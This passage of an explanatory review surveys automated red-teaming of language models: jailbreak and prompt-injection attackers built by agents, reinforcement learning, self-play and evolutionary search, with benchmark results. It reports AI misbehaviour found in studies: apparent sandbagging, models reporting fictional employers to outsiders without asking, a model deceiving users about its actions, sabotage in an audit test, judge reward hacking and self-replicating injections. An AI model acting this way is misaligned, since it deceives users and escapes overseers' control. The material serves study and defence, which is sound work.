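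The user states a goal in plain language. The agent picks from a toolkit of more than 45 attack methods, more than 450 ways of rewording or disguising a prompt, and more than 130 scoring programs. The toolkit includes PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN-Turbo and AutoRedTeamer. The agent then writes a script to run the test, collects the results and produces a report. The user can also ask for changes in plain language, such as trying another method on the same target.

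In the paper's one case study, the agent tested Meta's Llama Scout on 68 goals with three attack methods. It ran 674 attacks in about three hours, and the user wrote no code. The paper reports a success rate of 85%, but in its breakdown of outcomes, 401 of the 674 attacks (59.5%) ended in a jailbreak. It also gives rates of 96% to 100% for each of the three methods, which can't be shares of all attacks if only 59.5% of attacks succeeded. These rates may count goals on which a method succeeded at least once. Until that is clear, 59.5% is the safer figure to quote, though it relies on a judge that was the same model as the attacker, Kimi K2.

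The paper's subtitle describes a reduction "from weeks to hours", but nobody timed a human team on the same task. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's, and that a full assessment would take days. The case study shows that an agent can assemble known attacks into a working test, but it is still unclear how well it does this.

### Who should explain a failed attack?

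After a failed attack, an attacker in the style of PAIR has to work out what went wrong and write a better attack. Kang, Rawls and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the bank Capital One separated these two jobs in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) to see which model should do each.

They used DTAP-Bench, a set of simulated workplaces where the target is an agent with tools and a program checks whether the attack caused the harmful result. Some attacks came directly from the user, and others were prompt injections. Each comparison used the same underlying model for every role, so the only difference was whether the target's own session or a separate one did the job.

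| Who explains the failure | Who writes the next attack | All attacks | Direct misuse | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 57.3% | 73.1% | 49.4% |
| Target | Separate session | 63.2% | 76.0% | 56.8% |
| Target | Target | 46.2% | 53.7% | 42.8% |

The target was the better critic, especially for prompt injections, probably because an outside critic can't see the target's session. When a chatbot refuses a request, its reply shows most of what happened. But when an agent finishes a long task without doing what the attacker wanted, its final message may look the same whether it noticed the planted instruction, never opened the document containing it, or ran into a software error. The attacker needs to respond differently in each case, and the session record shows which one occurred.

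To test this explanation, Kang and colleagues removed the target's reasoning (the text a model writes to work through a task before it acts) from the session and kept the rest of the record. The success rate of later attacks fell by 6 to 17 percentage points. For example, direct attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 42% of the time with the reasoning and 25% without it. Even a full record of an agent's actions can therefore lack information from its reasoning that an attacker could use.

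Kang and colleagues judged the target's explanations of its own behaviour by whether the next attack did better, which doesn't establish that the explanations were accurate. The result also applies more to developers than to hostile outsiders, because someone who plants an instruction on a web page never gets to question the agent that read it.

The target was bad at writing the next attack, even after explaining the last failure. This was partly because it refused more often, with the share of tasks with a refusal rising from 13.9% to 47.8% when the target had to write attacks against itself. But refusals can't fully explain the result. In one setup with GPT-5.1, the target refused only 3.6% of the time, and the success rate for direct misuse still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues describe this as consistent with "sandbagging", or performing below one's ability, but don't claim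 that the model did it on purpose. Their comparison didn't include a setup in which a separate session explains the failure and the target writes the attack, so it's hard to say whether the target would write better attacks if it didn't also have to do the explaining.

### From prompts to whole scenarios

In most work since PAIR, the tester names a forbidden result and the attacker looks for a way to get it. A model can also misbehave when nobody has asked it to, for instance by lying to a user about what it has done. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that looks for this broader range of behaviour.

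The tester writes a seed instruction, a short description in ordinary language of a situation to explore. An auditing model then builds that situation around the target by writing the user messages, inventing tools, and making up their results. It responds to what the target does, and it can go back to an earlier point and try something else. At the end, a judging model scores the conversation on scales such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and people read the conversations that look worst.

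Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below GPT-5's. The highest scores, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and two other models, were almost three times as high. Anthropic developed both Petri and Sonnet 4.5, and it cautions that Sonnet 4.5's tendency to speculate about being tested complicates the comparison.

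Petri's individual discoveries may be more useful than its ranking. Petri put models to work as agents inside fictional companies, gave them routine tasks and left evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Some models tried to report it to outsiders without asking anyone. They did so more often when their instructions gave them a lot of independence and when the company's leaders were involved. A few tried it even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models were following a familiar kind of story more than weighing the harm. Testing with a list of forbidden requests would not have revealed this behavior, because it appeared while the models were doing routine tasks.

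Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seed instructions, for a total of 181, and changes to make the scenarios harder to recognise as tests. Anthropic also stopped relying on a single company's models to run the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each audited every target, and three judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored every conversation, giving 1,086 sets of scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by acting on its own initiative and then misdescribing what it had done when the user asked. The scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many seed instructions invite a given kind of misbehaviour.

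*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Anthropic passed Petri to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, in May 2026. Anthropic wanted other developers to see the results as neutral. Petri's third version, released at the same time, lets testers adjust the auditor and the target separately. Meridian Labs' add-on, *Petri Dish*, runs the target inside real coding software, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, with its real instructions and tools, so the auditor has less to invent.

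Petri's auditor does much of the work, but people still supply most of the ideas. Anthropic advises people writing seed instructions to brainstorm widely, talk to colleagues, try drafts on a few models, and read the resulting conversations to see where the auditor went wrong. People can also catch what automated audits miss. In an experiment to check its own audits, Anthropic included three models that were trying to sabotage the company. Its automated auditing agent, working alone, exposed one, and a human auditor who reviewed some of the material by hand caught the other two.

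## What changes when the attacking model is trained against its targets?

The attackers in PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo learn only from the text in their prompts, and their weights stay the same. Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The attacker writes a batch of attempts, the target replies, and the judge gives each attempt a score, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the attacker's weights slightly to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. After enough rounds, the attacker's first attempt resembles those it used to produce only after many tries.

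The attacker uses the same weights for every attack, so what it learns on one task can help it on another. But the tester needs a model that they can train and that won't refuse to write attacks. The attacker also has to succeed occasionally from the start, because if every attempt in a batch scores zero, the algorithm has no better attempt to reinforce.

### Why a single reward narrows the attacks

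The main drawback of training an attacker is mode collapse, in which it comes to rely on a narrow set of attacks. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of their trained attacker's questions contained the same word. Mode collapse can happen because training favors the tactic with the highest expected reward. Suppose an attacker has two tactics, one that works 60% of the time and one that works 50% of the time. If it uses the first with probability q, its expected reward is 0.6q + 0.5(1 − q), or 0.5 + 0.1q, which is highest when q is 1. Training therefore pushes the attacker to drop the second tactic, and the developer learns of only one of the two weaknesses. Even when two tactics work equally well, the attacker can end up using only one, because the algorithm keeps reinforcing whichever the attacker happened to try more often early on.

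Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) measured the problem and proposed a way round it in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. First, a language model produces a long and varied list of goals, either by brainstorming or by rewriting human testers' past requests. Each goal comes with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the reply urges the user to exercise. Reinforcement learning then trains the attacker to reach the goal it is given, and another language model answers the question to produce the reward. The goals don't have to work as attacks, since they are there to supply variety.

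The attacker could still use one tactic for every goal, such as always asking for a satirical article. Beutel and colleagues therefore had it write several attacks in a row on the same goal, showed it its earlier attempts, and rewarded it for novelty. The novelty score is 1 minus the similarity between the new attack and the closest earlier one. They computed similarity from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. In the full version, they first removed the part of each embedding that reflects the goal, so that mostly style and tactics remained. They multiplied the separate rewards together, so an attack received almost no reward if it failed or merely repeated an earlier one. They also had to penalise length, because the attacker could raise its novelty score by padding its prompts with arbitrary text.

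The table gives their results for jailbreaks of GPT-4 Turbo by a smaller attacker, about the size of GPT-3.5. A diversity of 0 means the attacks are all alike.

| How the attacker works | Success rate | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows one example, with no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained on one general reward | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Trained with a penalty for resembling earlier batches | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
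| Trained on separate goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Trained on separate goals and novelty | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Trained on separate goals and novelty of style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, so the success rates are only of historical interest, but the trade-off in the first two rows is still the clearest published example of mode collapse. The full method recovers over half of the lost diversity but lowers the success rate by 17 points.

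Those rates count any reply that a general filter for unsafe text flagged. When Beutel and colleagues measured instead whether the attack had reached its assigned goal, the two versions trained for novelty succeeded only 3% of the time. The success reward in this experiment averaged a score from the general filter and a score for the goal, so an attack that set off the filter but ignored its goal could still receive half the maximum, and the attacker mostly produced attacks of this kind. The goals had made the attacks more varied, but largely because a further reward kept each attack close to its example.

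The method did better on prompt injections, where the yes-or-no question was the only measure of success and the attacker couldn't get around it. The goals were mostly harmless, such as getting the target to include a certain phrase. The attacker trained on injections in web pages and was tested on injections in the results of software tools. Training raised the success rate from 2% to between 32% and 42%, and barely reduced overall diversity.

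Results also varied a lot between training runs. For the attacker penalized for resembling earlier batches, the 69% in the table has a margin of 42 points either way. That attacker had a better diversity score than plain reinforcement learning, but its prompts still looked fairly uniform to a human reader, so a rising score is only rough evidence that an attacker has found different weaknesses.

### When the target learns as well

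In these experiments, GPT-4 Turbo stayed the same while the attacker trained. When the target is fixed, training doesn't push the attacker away from an attack that works, and the attacker may end up specialized to the quirks of one model that its developer has since changed. Similarly, a defender trained on a fixed collection of attacks, as with RPO, may end up specialized to those attacks.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained the attacker and defender together. In their method, Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both roles in turn. As the attacker, it disguises a plain request, and as the defender, it answers the disguised version. A judging model scores the exchange, and both roles' rewards update the same weights. Each role can reason in private before it writes, so the defender never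 sees the attacker's plan. Once the defender has learned to resist an attack, that attack stops earning a reward, and the attacker has to look for another.

The theory behind this treats the contest as a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. The judge gives each exchange a score between −1 and 1, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower. Liu and colleagues prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt.

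The proof assumes that a bare refusal scores 0, meaning safe but useless, so a defender that refuses everything would score 0. At equilibrium the defender can't gain by switching strategies, so its average score must already be at least 0. The attacker can't gain by switching either, so no other prompt would bring the score below that average. Every prompt therefore results in a score of at least 0, which counts as safe.

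This is a good reason to try self-play, but it guarantees little about an actual model. Nobody knows how to make training on this scale reach an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues accept that it may be hard in practice. The theorem counts an answer as safe if the judge rates it safe, so a defender could satisfy it while giving harmful answers that the judge fails to recognise. Liu and colleagues also trained on a slightly different game from the one in the proof, adding rewards for formatting and for keeping the original request's intent, and some training on ordinary conversation.

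A defender that refuses everything is perfectly safe by the theorem's standard, so the training also includes some harmless starting requests. The attacker rewrites these to look suspicious without making them harmful, and the defender loses points if it refuses them.

Self-play, in which the attacker and defender train against each other, produced attacks that were 21.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The attacker with the fixed target began with varied prompts but converged on a few patterns, while the self-play attacker's prompts stayed more varied. The size of the difference suggests that training against a defender that is also learning slows this convergence, known as mode collapse, but does not stop it. On WildJailbreak, a public set of disguised requests, the self-play defender was 65.5% more robust than one trained on fixed attacks.

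### From Atlas to GPT-Red

Developers soon used trained attackers on their own products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes one built for Atlas, a web browser in which an agent can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning to find ways of hijacking the agent, so that the company could patch them before anyone else used them. But Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved.'"

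A much larger effort followed in July with OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which introduced an attacking model trained with about as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs. Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after the initial training on a mass of text, including teaching it to follow instructions and refuse requests. OpenAI said it used this much computing power because human testers can't produce enough varied attacks to train a model on, and because its latest models already scored near the maximum on the usual tests.

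OpenAI's GPT-Red learned by self-play against a collection of defending models that trained alongside it. It earned a reward for each valid failure it caused. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack while still completing their original task, so they couldn't win by doing nothing. Self-RedTeam uses only one opponent, and GPT-Red's variety of opponents probably matters. An attack that exploits a peculiarity of one defender will fail against the others, so the attacker does better with attacks that work on many models.

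Each training scenario had its own threat model, a statement of what the attacker controls and what counts as success. Depending on the scenario, GPT-Red might write part of a file on the user's computer, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. Limiting what the attacker controls keeps it from winning in ways no outsider could. Defining success makes the reward more reliable, because a program or a judge can check for a specific event, such as the agent sending a file to a particular address.

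By the end of training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then had it write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6, the model family it released in July 2026. Earlier, weaker versions of GPT-Red had done the same for each main model since GPT-5.3. One of them found a new kind of attack, which OpenAI calls "fake chain-of-thought", in which the planted text imitates the target's reasoning. The attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models.

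OpenAI compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, which had instructions to attack but no special training for it. Both tried to make a coding agent leak data in 10 scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in more of them and used fewer tokens. This supports the view that GPT-Red's training made it effective and that not just any strong model would have done as well. But with 10 scenarios, each one changes the success rate by ten percentage points, and the coding agent ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small model from an earlier generation. GPT-Red also beat human testers in a replica of a public competition and hijacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office.

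### How robust is GPT-5.6?

OpenAI reports that, on its hardest direct-injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against Sol 0.05% of the time.

OpenAI's safety report on the models, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), uses "direct injection" for a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions, such as those from an application's developer. This is close to what most researchers call a jailbreak. An indirect injection, the usual kind of prompt injection, arrives through a tool. OpenAI added its GPT-Red results to the system card on August 3, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the rates for indirect attacks as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for the smaller Terra and 2.94% for Luna, also a smaller model. Sol is therefore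 about 75 times as likely to fail on an indirect attempt as on a direct one, and the indirect rate should matter much more to someone who lets an agent read their email.

Both are per-attempt rates. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.05% success rate would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.9995^1000). At 3.77%, that chance would pass 50% on the 19th attempt and reach about 98% by the 100th.

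The real risk is probably spread less evenly than that, since a few weak scenarios can account for most of the successes, as happened with Claude Opus 5. The most useful number for a developer might be how many scenarios GPT-Red broke at least once.

A bigger reservation is that GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI tested it in scenarios held out from training, which rules out simple memorisation, but the attacker was the same. GPT-Red also finished training before GPT-5.6 did, so the defender had the advantage of adapting last, which Nasr and colleagues gave to the attacker. GPT-Red can still revise an attack when it sees how the target responds, which makes it a harder test than a fixed list. But OpenAI's account doesn't describe further training of GPT-Red against the finished GPT-5.6, which would be a fairer test of what a determined opponent could do.

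The system card allows a rough check, because OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol against known prompt injections that didn't adapt to it. The table shows the published scores converted to failure rates.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Direct attacks by GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| Indirect attacks by GPT-Red | 3.77% |
| Known attacks through connected apps | 0.0% |
| Stronger versions of known attacks, in search and tool use | 9.0% |

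If GPT-Red were the strongest attacker available, a fixed set of attacks shouldn't succeed more often. The 9.0% and the 3.77% come from different scenarios, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern is what one would expect if GPT-5.6 had become especially good at resisting the attacker it trained with. The fixed tests also confirm that the models have improved. On the search and tool-use test, the failure rate fell from 57.7% for GPT-5.1 to 30.3% for GPT-5.4.

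GPT-5.6 Sol did only about as well as GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's test of jailbreaks over longer conversations. In this test, the attacker probes the target, adapts and escalates over several messages, whereas in the GPT-Red tests it controls only one. OpenAI treats the evaluation as provisional and runs it without the extra safeguards that protect the public product. But if training against GPT-Red had made the model harder to manipulate in general, some improvement should have appeared here. The training seems instead to have made the model better at resisting the kinds of attack it practised on, as happened with image classifiers.

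A model can also become harder to attack by doing less, much as the PIGuard filter stopped attacks but interfered with ordinary tasks. OpenAI therefore checked GPT-5.6's general abilities and tested it for over-refusal, which means turning down legitimate requests. It found that normal capabilities were unaffected and concluded that the model had learned to recognise malicious instructions. This is plausible because GPT-Red's defenders earned rewards during training for completing their tasks. But OpenAI designed the over-refusal tasks itself, and the check covered only the model, not the separate cybersecurity safeguards around it. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that those safeguards hinder some legitimate users.

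The grader could also make mistakes. For the August results, OpenAI revised the grading in its direct-injection scenarios to remove ambiguities and make the grader harder to fool. An attacker trained on millions of verdicts will find the grader's mistakes as readily as the target's, and a defender then trained on those false successes learns to resist attacks that never worked. Beutel and colleagues identified this risk in 2024 and called it an open problem.

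### Since GPT-5.6

OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT firm ctsd, reports that Astra fails on 0.01% of direct injections and 8.5% of indirect ones, compared with 4.8% of indirect ones for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The 8.5% is more than twice the rate TechRepublic gave for Sol. That would contradict OpenAI's description if both figures came from the same test, so the tests were probably different. Both sets of figures show a gap between direct and indirect attacks, and the gap is wider for Astra.

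On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had also found prompt injections that copy themselves, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026). In simulations, an agent that read one would copy it into its own emails and files, where other agents could pick it up. OpenAI compared this to a computer worm and saw no effects outside the simulation. The company plans to train future models to resist such attacks. Outside commentators quoted by Cross would also limit which agents can write to files or send messages.

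## How does evolutionary search find attacks?

An evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidates (usually prompts), called the population, and builds new candidates from old ones. Each round has three steps. The first is variation, in which the program picks parents from the population and either changes one (mutation) or mixes two (crossover). The second is scoring, which measures how close each new candidate came to success and gives it a score called its fitness. The third is selection, which determines which candidates stay in the population and can become parents later.

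The search needs only the scores, so it works with black-box access. Varying text used to be the hard step, because random changes to a readable prompt mostly produce gibberish. A language model can rewrite a prompt and keep it readable, so most recent methods use one for mutation, as Nasr and colleagues did.

### Why keeping only the best narrows the search

The simplest selection rule keeps the candidates with the highest scores. Suppose one prompt in a population of 100 scores highest and therefore leaves twice as many descendants per round as any other. After t rounds, its descendants make up 2^t / (99 + 2^t) of the population, which is 56% after 7 rounds and 91% after 10. One of the other prompts may have been the start of an attack on a different weakness, but its descendants die out before the search can improve them.

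Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, describe evolutionary searches that often collapse onto a small family of successful prompts. This resembles mode collapse in a trained attacker, although no weights have changed. The best score in the population doesn't reveal the collapse because, as Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, it is close to the maximum as soon as a single attack works.

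### One winner per cell

In quality-diversity search, candidates compete only with others of the same kind. Most red-teaming versions build on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. The designer chooses two or more features and divides each into categories, which together form a grid called the archive. Each cell holds the best candidate found so far for one combination of categories, and a new candidate only has to outperform the one in its own cell.

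In this example of an archive with six cells, a 0 marks an empty cell.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Filled | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 4 of 6 | 2.2 |
| After | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 4 of 6 | 2.5 |

A new candidate scores 0.7 in the second cell and replaces the one that scored 0.4. A search that kept only the best candidate overall would have discarded it, because 0.7 is less than 0.9. If another candidate then scored 0.2 in the third cell, it would stay too, and might later become the parent of a better one.

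Researchers usually report an archive's coverage, which is the share of cells that are filled, and its QD-Score, which is the sum of the scores in all the cells. Neither is enough alone. An archive with six cells at 0.4 and one with three cells at 0.8 both have a QD-Score of 2.4, but the first may not contain any working attacks. Coverage can also rise without any new success, because the search usually keeps a failed attempt if its cell is empty.

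### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to use quality-diversity search to attack language models. Its archive has 100 cells, one for each combination of 10 risk categories, such as fraud, and 10 attack styles, such as role play.

In each round, the program picks a parent prompt at random from the archive and a different cell to fill, favouring cells where the current prompt scores badly. A language model rewrites the parent to fit the new cell's risk category, then rewrites it again to fit the new style. The program discards the result if its wording is too close to the parent's, which happened to about 24% of rewrites. Otherwise, the target answers it. A judging model then compares this answer with the one drawn by the cell's current prompt, and the program keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer.

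Choosing the destination first prevents the rewriting model from skipping whole categories. It also means the program doesn't have to classify each new prompt. The drawback is that a prompt gets its label from the instruction that produced it, even if the rewriting model followed that instruction poorly.

After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4, which was not used in the search, classified about 92% of the archived prompts as successful against small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All these models are now old. The rates cover only the final 100 prompts, selected from tens of thousands of candidates processed in batches, so they don't show how often attempts succeeded overall. Two simpler versions of the search did worse, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that never moved a prompt between cells.

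The similarity filter was essential to keeping the prompts varied, because dividing the archive into cells was not enough. Without the filter, the success rate rose to 99%, but the overlap in wording between prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79, where 1 means identical. The search had reused a few effective prompts in many cells.

The judge's method of evaluation also mattered. When Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the pairwise comparison with a numerical score from Llama Guard, the search raised that score but did worse according to GPT-4, which they interpret as reward hacking. The search also stalled, because once a prompt reaches the top of a fixed scale, no new prompt can beat it. A judge that compares two answers can still prefer one of them.

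The method is much weaker when the tester wants one particular result. On a public list of 100 specific harmful requests, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 7 according to the list's own classifier and 41 according to Llama Guard. PAIR, using the same model to write its prompts, succeeded on 1 and 11 by the same two measures. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that an undirected search is less likely to reach a specific goal. In a cybersecurity version of the method, the automated judge classified every archived prompt as a success, while a human expert accepted between 80% and 94%, depending on the target.

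Samvelyan and colleagues also used the attacks to train a defence. They ran the search 15 times against the small Llama 2 model, trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the runs, and tested it on the prompts from the other three. The success rate of those held-out prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran a new search from scratch against the retrained model, the success rate reached 39%. The training helped, but testing only on the held-out prompts would have made the model seem almost immune to these attacks.

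### Several prompts per cell

MAP-Elites discards a good prompt whenever a slightly better one lands in the same cell. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold any number of prompts that score above a threshold. It also returns to scoring each prompt separately, because comparing every new prompt with every prompt already in the cell would take too long.

Against one target, Ministral 8B, RainbowPlus collected an average of 10,418 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. The two methods scored about the same for variety in wording, at 0.84 on a scale where higher is more varied. But Dang and colleagues calculated RainbowPlus's score using only the best prompt in each cell of its archive, because the calculation is slow for large collections. The score therefore doesn't measure variety across all 10,418 prompts, many of which could be close variants of each other.

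The reported success rates also heavily favour RainbowPlus. On one set of starting prompts, Rainbow Teaming succeeded 2.8% of the time against Gemma 2 9B, while the best prompts per cell from RainbowPlus succeeded 89% of the time. But Rainbow Teaming probably ran well below its best in this comparison. Samvelyan and colleagues had passed 90% with it on every model they tried, using a rewriting model with 70 billion parameters. Dang and colleagues used one with 3 billion, ran half as many rounds, and attacked newer models.

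The comparison with AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of strategies, is closer. On HarmBench requests, RainbowPlus had an average success rate of 81.1% across 12 models, and AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 77.2%. Nearly all of the lead comes from the small Llama 2 model, where the rates were 79.0% and 36.3%. Over the other 11 models, the averages differ by about 0.3 points. On GPT-4.1 Nano, RainbowPlus did much worse, with 6.0% against 20.5%. Dang and colleagues suggest that a robust target may call for a practice phase like AutoDAN-Turbo's, which their method lacks. RainbowPlus is much faster, taking 1.45 hours per experiment compared with 13.5.

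### Training attackers to fill the grid

Wang and colleagues combined the archive with reinforcement learning. Their grid crosses 14 risk categories with 11 attack styles, for a total of 154 cells. They trained four copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as attackers and gave each its own share of the styles. The program periodically reassigned the styles according to what each attacker produced most.

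The reward multiplies three quantities: how unsafe the reply is, how likely it is to belong to the assigned risk category, and how likely the prompt is to be in the assigned style. An attacker that ignores its assignment therefore gets very little reward, which avoids the loophole in the jailbreak experiment by Beutel and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also stored past attacks by cell, so that training kept drawing on every kind of attack.

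The table shows the QD-Score, out of a possible 154, followed by coverage. GFlowNets trains a single attacker to produce each prompt with probability proportional to its reward, which should make it less likely to keep producing the same one.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 / 40% | 53.2 / 66% | 60.0 / 46% |
| One attacker, GFlowNets | 80.2 / 74% | 77.0 / 75% | 101.3 / 80% |
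| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 102.2 / 96% | 93.9 / 98% | 130.2 / 98% |

Dividing the QD-Score by the number of filled cells gives the average quality of an archived attack. On Llama 3.1, that average is about 0.69 for the new method and 0.70 for GFlowNets. On Qwen2.5, it is 0.86 for the new method and 0.85 for Rainbow Teaming. In these comparisons, the new method's gain in QD-Score comes almost entirely from filling more cells.

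Rainbow Teaming also started at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues gave it raw prompts from public benchmarks, but first trained their own attackers on prompts that PAIR had improved. On Llama 3.1, that preliminary training alone produced a QD-Score of 52.2 and coverage of 60%, well ahead of Rainbow Teaming.

Rainbow Teaming's low coverage may also result from how the prompts were sorted. Samvelyan and colleagues filed each prompt under the cell they had requested, while Wang and colleagues used judge models to sort prompts by content. Some rewrites probably missed their intended cell. Judge models also make errors, so Wang and colleagues relabelled the attack styles with a model that wasn't used in training. Their method's QD-Scores fell by 2% to 10%, but it still outperformed the other trained attackers on all three targets.

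The same kind of archive can hold attacks on agents. *T-MAP* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to look for prompts that lead an agent through a series of tool calls to a harmful outcome. Its judge examines the series of actions, because an agent can do damage without writing anything objectionable.

### A search with nothing to climb

An archive helps only if the scores distinguish better candidates from worse ones. In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) ran a small MAP-Elites search against four models. The search made no progress against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even with more rounds, because every kind of attack peaked at the same ambiguous score of 0.4.

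Mitra attributes this to the model's habit of deflecting requests without refusing them outright. The judge may also have contributed. It checked for refusal phrases and could give only a few scores, so replies that differed in substance could easily tie. Mitra doesn't claim that a larger search would also fail.

The search filled only 36 of its 216 cells. In Mitra's design, even a failed attempt fills an empty cell, so the search never produced the other 180 combinations. The empty cells are not evidence that the targets would have resisted those combinations.

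### What a grid leaves out

The main limit of a predefined grid is that it records variety only along the axes its designers chose. Two prompts can share a risk category and a style but work for unrelated reasons, and Rainbow Teaming keeps only one of them because they share a cell. Conversely, one trick reworded for ten risk categories fills ten cells and looks like ten different attacks. A grid of forbidden requests also has no cell for some failures that occur during routine work, such as when models tested with Petri reported their fictional employers to outsiders.

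Samvelyan et al. and Dang et al. both list the fixed axes as a limitation of their methods. Adding categories helps only with kinds of failure that someone has already thought of, and the number of cells to fill grows quickly. A third axis with ten categories would increase Rainbow Teaming's 100 cells to 1,000. Wang et al. note that a different list of styles could change their scores, and they leave testing this to future work.

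### Letting the groups form during the search

Three 2026 papers from the Rochester Institute of Technology replace the grid with speciation, which sorts similar prompts into groups, called species, during the search. In the basic version, the highest-scoring prompt in each species is its leader. A new prompt joins the species with the nearest leader if it is similar enough to that leader. Otherwise it goes into a reserve, where it may later found a new species, so a kind of attack that nobody anticipated can get its own group. Each species has a maximum size, and one that stops improving no longer supplies parents.

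In the first paper, from January, Shelar and Desell compared the search with and without species. They used a Google moderation tool to score replies for toxicity from 0 to 1. The results with species looked promising: the highest score was about 0.73, compared with 0.47 without, and the prompts covered more topics. But they ran each version only five times, each of these scores is the best from any run, and the comparison didn't include a search with a grid.

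A larger test in June did not confirm the speciated search's higher peak. In *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) ran the speciated search, the plain search and RainbowPlus seven times each, with 1,000 evaluations per run. The speciated search had the lowest median peak, but these differences were not statistically significant. It was also reliably slower to reach high scores.

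Which method produced more varied prompts depended on the measure. Among the 50 highest-scoring prompts in each run, those from RainbowPlus were further apart in meaning on average, while those from the speciated search formed more separate clusters. Prompts can be spread out without forming distinct groups, and a tester might want either property. When Shelar and Desell divided the work among four parallel processes, the search ended with more species but no reliable gain in peak toxicity.

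The November paper, *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026), examined how the program decides that two prompts are similar. It combined two similarity measures with two grouping methods. One measure compares embeddings, and the other asks a language model whether each prompt implies the other. One grouping method uses leaders, as before. The other, density-based grouping, links neighbouring prompts into chains, so two very different prompts can end up in the same species if enough intermediate prompts connect them.

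They ran each combination ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run, and averaged the scores of the 50 best prompts in each run. The table gives medians across runs.

| Similarity measure | Grouping | Score of best 50 | Number of species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Leaders | 0.69 | 89 |
| Embeddings | Density | 0.80 | 55 |
| Implication | Leaders | 0.63 | 60.5 |
| Implication | Density | 0.80 | 2 |
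| No species | None | 0.60 | None |

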